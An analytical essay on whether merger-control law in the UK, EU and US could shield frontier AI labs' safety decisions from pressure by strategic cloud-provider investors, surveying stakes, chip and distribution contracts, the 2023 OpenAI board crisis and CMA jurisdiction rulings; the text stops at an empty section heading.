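# Whether merger-control remedies could protect a frontier AI lab's safety independence

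## Frontier labs, their strategic investors and how merger control works

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that develop the most capable general AI models. The largest outside investors in both include cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which rent computing power to other businesses over the internet. These providers also supply the labs with chips and sell the labs' models to their own customers.

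The arrangement can go wrong when a lab and its largest investor disagree about a release. Suppose the lab's tests suggest that a new model would help people break into computer systems. The lab wants to hold the model back for three months while it works on safeguards, but the investor has customers waiting for it. The lab normally has the formal right to delay. Whether it can use that right in practice depends on how the investor could respond, and an investor that also provides the lab's chips and a large part of its sales could put a lot of pressure on it.

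Merger control is the law under which an authority may review, block or impose conditions on deals that give one firm ownership of, or influence over, another. An authority might be able to use those conditions to stop an investor from steering how a lab handles dangerous models, but this is difficult, mainly because merger control was designed to protect competition.

### What labs and cloud providers get from each other

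A lab needs money, chips and customers, and a cloud provider can supply all three. It usually does so through a cloud-lab deal, in which the provider invests in the lab and the two also sign contracts for computing power, distribution or licences.

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, ordered five companies to provide information on three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. FTC staff found in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) that the labs had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff called this circular spending and thought providers might use it to reduce their potential losses. The providers also got equity, some rights to a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, consultation rights, exclusivity and access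 to the labs' intellectual property and financial data. The staff took no view on whether anyone had broken the law.

The chip contracts have since grown much larger than the investments. Amazon announced with its first-quarter results for 2026 that Anthropic would get up to five gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and that OpenAI had committed to about two gigawatts, starting in 2027. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, "regardless of actual usage". *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported these figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800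 billion, against $131 billion on hand. Anthropic has to earn most of the difference by selling models.

Anthropic also makes many of its sales through the same cloud providers. In 2023 it made 11% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces, where the provider keeps a fee on each sale. Between January and September 2026 the share was about 44%, according to prospectus figures reported by Lichtenberg. OpenAI is also selling more through cloud providers. OpenAI (2026) announced on December 1 that its models had grown faster than any other model developer's on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, after less than six months there.

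Providers also depend on the labs. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter to September 30, 2026. That was about 11% of Microsoft's total, and more than Microsoft made from Xbox. A provider that cut off a lab to punish it would lose sales, which makes the threat less believable. This revenue also gives the provider a strong interest in the lab's release schedule.

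Cloud providers that invest in a lab are strategic investors, meaning that their own businesses gain or lose from what the lab does. A pension fund that owns shares in a lab mostly wants the share price to rise. Google wants that too, but it also rents chips to Anthropic, takes a fee when customers buy Anthropic's model Claude through its cloud, and sells a rival model, Gemini, to many of the same businesses. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

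So an investor may not always push for early release. One with a competing model might welcome a delay to the lab's launch, or want heavier restrictions on a product that is taking its customers. Pressure to release early is the more obvious worry, and most of the argument concerns it, but a remedy that guarded only against haste would leave the lab exposed to pressure in the other direction.

### Who owns how much

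The percentages for Anthropic are recent, because the company listed its shares on November 19, 2026. Those for OpenAI are older and less certain. Lee (2026), in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*, reported in August that Amazon had finished funding its investment in OpenAI. Microsoft's latest percentage comes from an account of its March 2026 figures on the aggregator site bubbles.town, and any shares OpenAI has issued since then will have reduced it.

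| Investor and lab | Stake | Money put in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | about 27% if all its securities became shares (March 2026) | $11.8 billion of a $13 billion commitment | bubbles.town |
| Amazon in OpenAI | about 5% (August 2026) | $50 billion | Lee |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6%, no votes (November 2026) | about $18 billion | Lichtenberg |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4%, no votes (November 2026) | about $33 billion | Lichtenberg |

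Early investors got a much larger stake in a lab for each dollar than later investors do. Microsoft paid less than a quarter as much for its OpenAI shares as Amazon did, and got a stake about five times as large. Google and Amazon made most of their investments in Anthropic after January 2025. When FTC staff finished their study that month, Google's publicly reported total was $2.55 billion and Amazon's was $8 billion.

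The headline stakes exclude notes that Amazon could convert into Anthropic shares. Full conversion would take its stake to 23.6%, but the notes convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12%, a cap that Amazon chose not to waive for the listing. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google's contract limited its stake to 15%. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, $10 billion at once and the rest on milestones, and it has not yet paid the full amount. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the listing documents that Google can tie the remaining $30 billion to revenue targets. Postponing a product could therefore put some of that funding at risk.

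Some investors back both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon owns part of each. Microsoft, OpenAI's oldest large backer, committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025 and bought more shares in a private placement alongside the listing. Nvidia, which sells chips across the industry, committed $10 billion to Anthropic and joined the same placement.

These holdings affect the investors' own results. Microsoft includes its share of OpenAI's profit or loss in its accounts, which reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. For the full year to June 2026, Microsoft reported a net gain of $6.5 billion on the investment, mostly because OpenAI's restructuring left Microsoft with a smaller share of a much more valuable company. Lichtenberg calculated that Amazon and Google together had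 an unrealized gain of roughly $260 billion on Anthropic on the day it listed. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's study when she chaired the agency, said that week that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

### Safety decisions and safety independence

A safety decision is a lab's decision to train, test, release, restrict, delay or withdraw a model because of the harm it might do. A lab that postpones a launch because it has run out of chips has made a business decision, even if the public ends up safer. Launches are often delayed for several reasons at once, and a lab in a dispute with its investor has a strong incentive to describe a commercial delay as a safety delay. Any rule that protects safety decisions therefore needs a way to distinguish them from business decisions.

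Safety independence is the lab's ability to make safety decisions on its own judgment, without an investor being able to determine or punish them. An investor determines a decision when it has a vote, a veto or a contractual right that settles it. It punishes a decision when it lets the lab choose but then harms it for the choice, for instance by sending the next batch of chips to someone else. Anthropic has told its shareholders, as an ordinary business risk, that its cloud providers may put other customers first, "including competitors in which they have invested".

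The definition depends on what the investor is able to do, even if it has never done it. Managers who expect to lose chips over a delay may never propose one, and an authority would then find no threat on record.

An investor that thinks a delay is pointless can tell the lab so without compromising the lab's safety independence, and the investor may be right. It may also be more careful than the lab, since a large public company has a reputation to lose and lawyers who worry about it. Safety independence protects the lab's judgment, good or bad, so whether it makes anyone safer depends on how good that judgment is.

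This is why independence from an investor has to be kept separate from independence from the lab's own management. Anthropic's seven co-founders control the company through a single special share, and Amazon and Google have no votes. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, and concludes that they and the employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to help govern it. If the founders released a model over the objections of their own safety staff, safety independence in the sense above would still be fully intact, and a condition that binds Amazon could not improve the founders' judgment.

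Merger remedies also cannot remove commercial pressure in general. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. This competition would push Anthropic to release models quickly even if Amazon and Google sold all their shares.

The chip contracts are hard to place on either side of this line. The lab's duty to pay Google $121.3 billion whatever happens gives it a reason to keep selling models, and that reason would be just as strong if Google owned no shares. But Google negotiated as investor, landlord and distributor, and the lab may have accepted terms from an investor that it would have refused from a mere supplier. The case for using a merger remedy to remove the pressure is weak if the pressure would exist without the supplier's stake, and stronger if the investment and the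 contract were agreed together.

### How merger control works

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers and decides on them itself. The European Commission does the same for larger deals that affect the EU. In the US, the FTC shares the work with the Justice Department, and an agency that wants to stop a deal generally has to persuade a judge. Although the procedures differ considerably, each authority has to go through the same four steps: jurisdiction, a theory of harm, a remedy and enforcement.

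A merger authority has jurisdiction over a deal if the merger statute covers that kind of deal. This is seldom hard to show when one company buys the whole of another. It is much harder when a cloud provider takes a 14% non-voting stake in a lab and signs a ten-year chip contract, and the answer varies by place. UK law can cover an investor with "material influence" over a company's policy, while EU law requires "decisive influence".

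The authority then needs a theory of harm, a reasoned account of how the deal would damage competition. A standard example is a supplier that buys one of its customers and then restricts supplies to that customer's rivals. FTC staff named several concerns about cloud-lab deals that could become theories of harm. A provider might limit computing power for labs other than its partner, contracts might make it too expensive for a lab to change clouds, or a provider might use what it learns about a lab's models to build its own. None of these concerns is about a lab's freedom to hold back a dangerous model, and an authority that wanted to protect that freedom would have to explain why losing it would reduce competition.

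An authority that finds harm can oppose the deal or accept a remedy, a binding condition that removes the harm. The UK calls this an undertaking, the EU a commitment, and the US a consent order or consent decree.

A structural remedy changes who owns a business or asset, as when the CMA ordered Meta in 2022 to sell Giphy, a library of animated images it had bought two years earlier. A behavioural remedy restricts or requires certain conduct. When Google bought Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, the European Commission had Google promise to keep European users' health data out of its advertising business for ten years. Applied to a lab, a structural remedy might make Amazon sell its shares, and a behavioural one might oblige Amazon to keep delivering chips on the agreed terms even when the lab delays a model. A sale alone would leave the chip contract unchanged, although it looks like the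 stronger measure.

The remedy, which is the third step, also has to fit the harm established in the second. If the authority has shown only that Google might misuse Anthropic's pricing data, it can restrict the flow of that data, but it cannot add a rule about model releases just because the rule seems like a good idea.

A sale is simple to enforce because it is over once the buyer has paid. A promise about conduct has to be monitored for years, often by a monitoring trustee, an independent person or firm that checks compliance and reports to the authority. Timing is a further problem with frontier labs, because if an investor pressures a lab into releasing a dangerous model, a fine the following year does not undo the release. By comparison, a supplier that overcharges for six months in breach of an undertaking can repay the money.

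## How an investor can reach a lab's safety decisions

Shareholders usually influence a company by voting, but votes matter little in cloud-lab deals. Amazon and Google have no votes in Anthropic, and Microsoft's votes in OpenAI have mostly covered the usual protections for large investors. A cloud provider that wanted to change a lab's decision about a release would more likely use its position as funder, supplier, licensee or distributor.

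The public evidence comes mainly from two regulators and a lawsuit. FTC staff read contracts and internal documents for their 2025 study, and published many of the terms without naming the partners. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a CMA decision that did not find jurisdiction, drew on internal documents from both companies. Elon Musk's lawsuit accuses OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. It went to trial in April 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Nearly all of this evidence concerns commercial decisions, such as when to start charging for a product, so it is mostly an inference that an investor could influence a safety decision in the same way.

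### Votes, board seats and consultation rights

Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion in 2019, gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions" at the lab, according to an internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire found among documents from the Musk lawsuit. These decisions included changes to OpenAI's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Each needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much they had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it had an effective veto.

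Nothing on that list is a safety decision, but an investor can use a veto over one decision to gain influence over another. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure in 2025, and Microsoft could have asked for concessions in return. OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to increase its influence. The CMA redacted what that influence concerned, so readers of the public text cannot tell whether it included safety.

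A director can affect every safety decision that comes before the board, and can vote to replace the chief executive. Microsoft had the right to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit board under its 2019 and 2021 agreements, but never used it. In December 2023 it got the right to appoint a board observer, who may attend meetings and read board papers but may not vote. It gave up that right in July 2024. Separately, Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

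An observer mainly gets early warning. An investor that learns from a board paper that the lab is considering a delay can start arguing before the directors decide. OpenAI's own directors did not always get such warning. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two members of the nonprofit board, testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. An investor who could text Altman was probably better informed than some directors.

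Some contracts give investors this kind of access. FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the provider's executives consult with or advise the lab, that at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions, and that providers had used these rights to varying degrees. When Microsoft gave up its observer, a company spokesperson said that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI and that regular stakeholder meetings would support collaboration on safety and security. An investor can use such meetings to ask for either more or less testing.

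The court filings include a small example of OpenAI consulting an investor. In January 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman asked if he had a preference, and Nadella replied that "getting this in place sooner is best". OpenAI launched the subscription on February 1. The decision was purely commercial, and the exchange may not have affected it, because the service had run out of capacity and Altman already wanted to move quickly. But a lab's chief executive might consult an investor in the same way about when to launch a model.

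### Funding and computing power

In 2022, the goal people at OpenAI cited most often was $100 million in revenue, according to notes Mira Murati, then a vice president there, took at the time. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wanted OpenAI to reach this target to justify the next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. GeekWire reports that OpenAI responded by expanding its sales effort and building up its business with large companies. Microsoft invested the $10 billion in January 2023.

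A revenue target can affect safety decisions even if its terms don't cover safety. A lab that has to earn $100 million by December will find it harder to postpone a launch in October, and may move engineers from testing to products. Google's right to set revenue targets for its remaining funding could put Anthropic in a similar position. However, Murati's reported testimony does not connect OpenAI's target to a skipped test or an early release. Her knowledge of Microsoft's condition was also second-hand. She heard of it from Altman, who may have found it useful for motivating staff.

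Funding gives an investor less power once the lab can raise money elsewhere. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from Microsoft and other investors, including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and obtained a $4.4 billion credit line from banks. The CMA concluded that this had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's money.

Computing power is harder to replace. A lab needs chips to train a model, test it and run it for customers, so a supplier that delivers late can disrupt all three. The CMA found that Microsoft's control of OpenAI's computing let Microsoft exert "significant pressure" on OpenAI, which could affect OpenAI's incentives to act independently. Most of the supporting examples are blacked out. In one partly legible commercial example, Microsoft had done something that made it harder for OpenAI to work with companies on other clouds.

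Microsoft loosened these terms in January 2025. It kept a right of first refusal over new computing capacity but let OpenAI build additional capacity with other suppliers, mainly for research and training. Microsoft remained the only host for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies connect their software to the models. OpenAI therefore gained more freedom in training models than in releasing them. The restriction on releases has since weakened too, because Amazon began selling OpenAI's models in 2026.

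Moving to another supplier takes a long time. FTC staff found that OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its systems to Microsoft's cloud, and that changes to its public code suggest it was still moving them 17 months later. A lab that builds its models around Amazon's or Google's own chips would have to rewrite software as well as move data, since each company offers its chips only through its own cloud. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), which Commissioner Andrew Ferguson joined, dissents from the part of the staff's study that covers switching costs but praises the study's detail on the partnerships.

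Whether a provider would cut off a lab is uncertain. In an internal document that FTC staff obtained, one provider reasoned that it could resell the infrastructure it was building for its lab partner, or use it internally, if the lab could not raise more money. Either option would reduce the provider's losses from a cut-off. But Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". According to GeekWire, he explained that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams.

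When each side can badly hurt the other, a provider is more likely to deliver chips late or bargain harder over the next contract than to cut off the lab's access to computing. An authority would struggle to recognise this as punishment for a safety decision, because chip deliveries run late for many reasons and the provider can usually point to one of them.

### Licences, consent rights and launch-parity clauses

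A licence can let an investor bypass a lab's decision without having to change it. Suppose a lab finishes a model, finds it dangerous and decides not to release it. If a cloud provider that invested in the lab already has a copy, and a licence that covers it, the provider can still release the model. This risk depends on whether the licence covers unreleased models and when the lab has to hand them over.

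Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property when the CMA reviewed the partnership, with exceptions including artificial general intelligence (AGI). FTC staff found that several partnerships gave providers access to some of the labs' core technology, sometimes with rights to test or commercialise it. Some providers also got access to the labs' methods for testing and deploying models. At least one lab and its provider exchanged employees, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. A provider that has the model and people who know how to run it needs little further help from the lab.

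Nadella told the court that Microsoft did not control OpenAI but had acquired rights to its technology, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). The distinction matters in merger law, but a company that holds a dangerous model and has the right to sell it can put it on the market without controlling the lab. Nadella made a similar point in November 2023, when he said that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data".

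Consent rights give the investor a say over the lab's customers and partners. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company seems to have built its own product on OpenAI's API. Around the same time Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features on its devices, and the CMA thought Microsoft had been content to let that deal happen. Both cases were commercial, but the same kind of right could affect safety if the contract required the investor's consent before the lab could give a model to outside testers or limit it to a few trusted customers.

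A launch-parity clause bars a lab from offering a new model itself earlier than on its partner's cloud, or in a better version. FTC staff found that at least one partnership had this effect. In an internal document, one cloud provider listed areas where it had sought parity with its lab, including features, pricing and marketing. Its "core ask" was to get models and updates at the same time as the lab.

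The launch-parity clause lets a lab hold a model back everywhere, but it makes releasing one in stages difficult. The lab might want to offer a powerful model first to a few thousand users of its own service, where its staff can watch for misuse and withdraw the model within minutes. Under the clause, it would have to offer the model on the partner's cloud as well, or wait. The clause might also prevent the lab from withdrawing a model only from the partner's cloud if it found criminals using it there. A slow partner could also delay a launch that the lab considered safe. FTC staff discussed the clause as a commercial term, so these effects on safety are inferences from how it works.

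Contracts could also set rules for the models' behaviour. Holyoak suggested that the agency might look at whether agreements between cloud providers and labs include design requirements that change what consumers see. She was concerned about restrictions on speech and raised the issue as a question for future study. An investor could use similar terms to make a lab's usage rules stricter or looser, and the lab would then need the investor's agreement to change them.

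### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no say in the decision and got less than an hour's notice before the public announcement. The CMA found that the dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft.

Microsoft's lawyers spent the weekend preparing a new subsidiary, and on Sunday evening the company announced that it had hired Altman to run a new research lab there. The next day, a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and stepped down. On Tuesday morning, Microsoft confirmed that it would hire any of them who wanted to join. By that night, OpenAI had announced Altman's return, and Toner and McCauley were leaving the board. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft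 had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion.

An offer to hire a lab's staff can affect every kind of safety decision, because directors cannot enforce a decision if the people who would carry it out have left. Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff was probably more attractive because Microsoft also had chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could hope to continue their work. The offer's influence also depended on the staff siding with Altman. An investor would find it much harder to use the same threat against a delay that the lab's own engineers supported.

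The CMA judged that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events. It noted that OpenAI's staff and executives had organised the petition, and that Microsoft had hardly communicated with the board directly. But it also thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support.

Text messages that came out in the lawsuit show that Altman asked Microsoft's executives about possible members of the new board. GeekWire described their replies as close to a "shadow veto". Scott gave a "strong strong no" to one candidate, whom GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* identifies as Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and to William Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board.

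"Veto" is probably too strong a word for Microsoft's influence over who joined OpenAI's board. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called the economist Larry Summers too risky, but Summers joined anyway. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. This fits the CMA's view that Microsoft's role in choosing the board was not decisive.

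The dismissal was not itself a safety decision. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave Nadella no more specific reason, according to his testimony. Microsoft mainly feared that OpenAI's employees would leave for a competitor. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested for the board had a background in safety, Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing. An investor with these priorities could unintentionally weaken a lab's safety oversight by helping to choose directors for other qualities.

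### Evidence from actual safety decisions

Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body for safety decisions whose processes Microsoft and OpenAI established in 2021. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and the board reviewed any model that reached one before its first release or its use in further products. Several models, including GPT-4, went through this process. As an investor, Microsoft therefore had a formal part in checking OpenAI's models when no law required such a review.

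The joint board did not always work as intended, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. In winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval.

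Microsoft's role was very different in these two cases. With the enhancements, the directors had reason to worry about their own chief executive, who had overstated what a body that included Microsoft had approved. In India, Microsoft itself bypassed the review, and it didn't need a vote or a threat because it already had the model.

The India test is this partnership's closest example of an investor overriding a safety process. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, the test was one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman. McCauley testified that she had worried he was not open enough with the board for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. But the directors objected largely to Altman's silence, and it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had tried to stop Microsoft. The court record may also be one-sided, because Musk's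 side selected many of the exhibits to support his case.

OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft did not have even material influence over it, and that OpenAI alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources among research and training, safety work, and commercial products. In September 2024 it instead pointed to Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. The companies were changing their computing terms around then, which gave OpenAI a reason to stress its dependence. The CMA still found that OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. It did not examine whether Microsoft had influenced particular safety decisions, because its test concerned commercial policy.

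Both labs have since put off work for safety reasons while strategic investors held large stakes in them. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic became a listed company, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

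These decisions are good evidence that a lab with a large strategic investor can still delay. The investors may have objected privately, though, and both delays were fairly short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and Anthropic's training delay did not take any existing product away from customers.

Amodei also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause could cost Amazon and Google more than the training delay would, because they earn fees on Claude sales. It has no fixed end date, and the longer it lasts, the more reason they will have to press for a release.

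## Whether an authority can review the deal at all

An authority can attach conditions to an investment only if its merger statute covers that investment. The CMA opened five reviews of AI partnerships in 2023 and 2024. It found it had no jurisdiction over four and cleared the fifth without conditions.

### What counts as a merger in the UK

The Enterprise Act 2002 lets the CMA review any "relevant merger situation". For a deal to qualify, two businesses must come under common ownership or control, the deal must pass a UK size test, and the CMA must act within a time limit.

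The Act recognises three levels of control. An investor with a controlling interest usually has more than half of the votes. An investor with de facto control lacks a majority but can determine the company's policy in practice. An investor with material influence can affect that policy but not determine it. Moving up a level can create a new merger situation, even if the investor has owned shares for years.

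"Policy" means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial goals. When a lab releases a model or withdraws it from sale seems to fit this definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers how much testing a lab does, or a decision to stop training a model it had no plans to sell. None of the five reviews had to decide this.

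According to the law firm Willkie, material influence generally covers stakes of 25% or more, and smaller ones if the investor also has something like a board seat. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) cites several other sources of influence from the authority's guidance. These include an investor's ability to threaten to withdraw loans if the company does not follow a particular policy, and a company being less willing to pursue strategies that it thinks would cause conflict with the investor. A lab whose managers never propose a delay because they expect Google to object would fit the second description well, so the UK test can in principle cover a loss of safety independence even when there is no record of a threat.

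According to the Mistral decision, a computing contract can confer material influence only if the lab depends on the provider so much that the provider can materially influence the lab's commercial policy. The CMA considers whether the contract is exclusive and whether other terms restrict the lab's commercial freedom, for instance in deciding how to sell its technology. It applies the same reasoning to distribution contracts.

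When the CMA decided the first four cases, a deal was large enough to review if the target's UK turnover exceeded £70 million, or if the two businesses together supplied or bought at least 25% of some kind of goods or services in the UK and the deal added to that share. The CMA had a lot of freedom in how it measured the share. Latham & Watkins' *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime* (2026) notes that it can use value, cost, price, quantity, capacity, number of workers, or "some other criterion, of whatever nature".

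In January 2025 the turnover threshold rose to £100 million, and a new test for large acquirers took effect. A deal now also qualifies if one business has UK turnover above £350 million and supplies at least a third of some good or service in the UK, as long as the other business has some connection to the UK. The two businesses do not have to compete. Google would probably pass this test on its search engine alone.

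The time limit is four months from the completion of the deal or from when the important facts become public or reach the CMA, whichever is later.

### Influence without votes

| Deal | Date of decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 17, 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 4, 2024 | Jurisdiction established, but no realistic prospect of harm to competition |
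| Amazon and Anthropic | September 27, 2024 | Failed both size tests; the CMA left influence open |
| Google and Anthropic | November 19, 2024 | No material influence; Anthropic also below the turnover threshold |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 5, 2025 | Material influence since 2019, with no increase to de facto control |

Mistral, a French AI developer, was an easy case. Microsoft had invested €15 million through bonds that could convert into less than 1% of the shares. Microsoft had no board seat or special vetoes. Mistral got most of its computing power elsewhere, and several other companies distributed its models.

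Google's investment in Anthropic was a harder case, and the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) shows how much an investor can hold without having material influence. Google had non-voting shares and notes convertible into more of them. It supplied chips, distributed Claude, and had a right to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The consultation right was in a side letter first written in October 2022, but the CMA learned of the rights in that letter only in April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon.

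The CMA accepted that consultation rights could contribute to material influence, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic also used Amazon as its primary cloud provider and sold its models through several channels. Internal documents showed a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, but most of it was technical, and the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google on commercial policy.

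The argument about other investors is weaker for a safety decision than for most commercial ones. Amazon and Google compete for Anthropic's computing contracts, so each has a reason to resist a strategy that favours the other. But if Anthropic stops releasing new models, both could lose fees on Claude, and both might press for a release. UK law treats each investor separately unless they act together to secure or exercise control, and two investors who complain separately about a delay are not acting together in that sense.

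A deal for non-voting shares can still fall under UK review, because the CMA looks at substance as well as legal form. But without votes or a board seat, the most straightforward evidence of influence is missing. The CMA then has to show influence from contracts and internal messages, and if it cannot, it has no power to impose a remedy. An investor that expects a review can therefore give up its votes and keep its chip contract, which is probably the better source of influence. Votes are even less useful as evidence at Anthropic, because its founders' special share currently outvotes everyone else on most matters.

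### Size, and hiring a lab's staff

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because the partnership met neither threshold for review. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the CMA measured the two companies' share of supply in various ways but never found a share of 25% or more. Amazon had by then invested $4 billion and had consultation rights much like Google's. The CMA said that such rights and contracts could contribute to material influence.

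Three weeks earlier, Microsoft's deal with Inflection, a much less successful start-up with a chatbot called Pi, had passed the share-of-supply test. In March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired several former Inflection employees, who were in fact almost the whole team, and it also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) measured share by visits to chatbot websites in the UK, and counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. The combined share exceeded 25%, although Inflection added no more than five percentage points.

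Microsoft had argued that there was no merger. It said that the employees had each chosen to resign and accept a job, that no offer depended on how many others accepted, and that Inflection still owned its products. It saw hiring people as part of a competitive labour market.

The CMA disagreed. Under the Act, an "enterprise" means all or part of the activities of a business, so the legal company does not have to change hands. The CMA asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by recruiting people separately. It found that the former Inflection team could continue its work on consumer AI inside Microsoft, with shared expertise and established projects. Microsoft had also paid for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring, and the job offers depended on that waiver. The CMA thought hiring the core team would have been enough even without the licence.

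If OpenAI's staff had accepted Microsoft's offer of jobs in November 2023, the CMA could probably have treated the move as a merger under this reasoning. But the offer itself helped to bring Altman back, and no merger took place. Merger control therefore gives a lab's safety independence little protection against a threat to hire its staff, because it applies only once they have left.

Only the Inflection review went on to assess whether the deal harmed competition. The CMA cleared it because Pi had very few users and rivals could easily copy its features.

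### Why Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was out of time

The CMA found that Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI since its first investment in July 2019. The four-month period for reviewing that influence had long passed when the investigation opened in December 2023.

The CMA had considered the partnership twice before. In 2019 its mergers intelligence staff, who look for deals that may deserve an investigation, saw no reason to open one, because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about its new agreements with OpenAI. The CMA again decided against an investigation, because Microsoft had probably held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and the new agreements did not change that.

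The CMA probably never had a good opportunity to review Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI had no UK sales, and the deal was unlikely to meet either size test. By the time OpenAI was important, Microsoft had acquired its influence too long ago for the CMA to review it. Other strategic investors could escape review in the same way, since a cloud provider may invest in a lab long before the lab earns much money.

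That left de facto control. The CMA suspected that Microsoft might have moved up to that level when Altman returned to OpenAI. After 15 months it concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" but could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. OpenAI had found other investors, obtained computing power from other suppliers and pursued deals that did not suit Microsoft.

The difference between these levels corresponds roughly to the two parts of safety independence. An investor with de facto control could determine a lab's safety decisions. An investor with material influence might be unable to determine those decisions but still able to punish the lab for them. Once the deadline for reviewing material influence has passed, UK merger control protects the lab only against an investor that gains the power to make its safety decisions.

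Microsoft also benefited from acknowledging during the investigation that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, although OpenAI at first denied this. If the CMA had found that this influence began in late 2023, it might have had a new merger to review. An investor in Microsoft's position therefore has good reason to claim the earliest possible start date for its influence.

### What changed while the CMA was investigating

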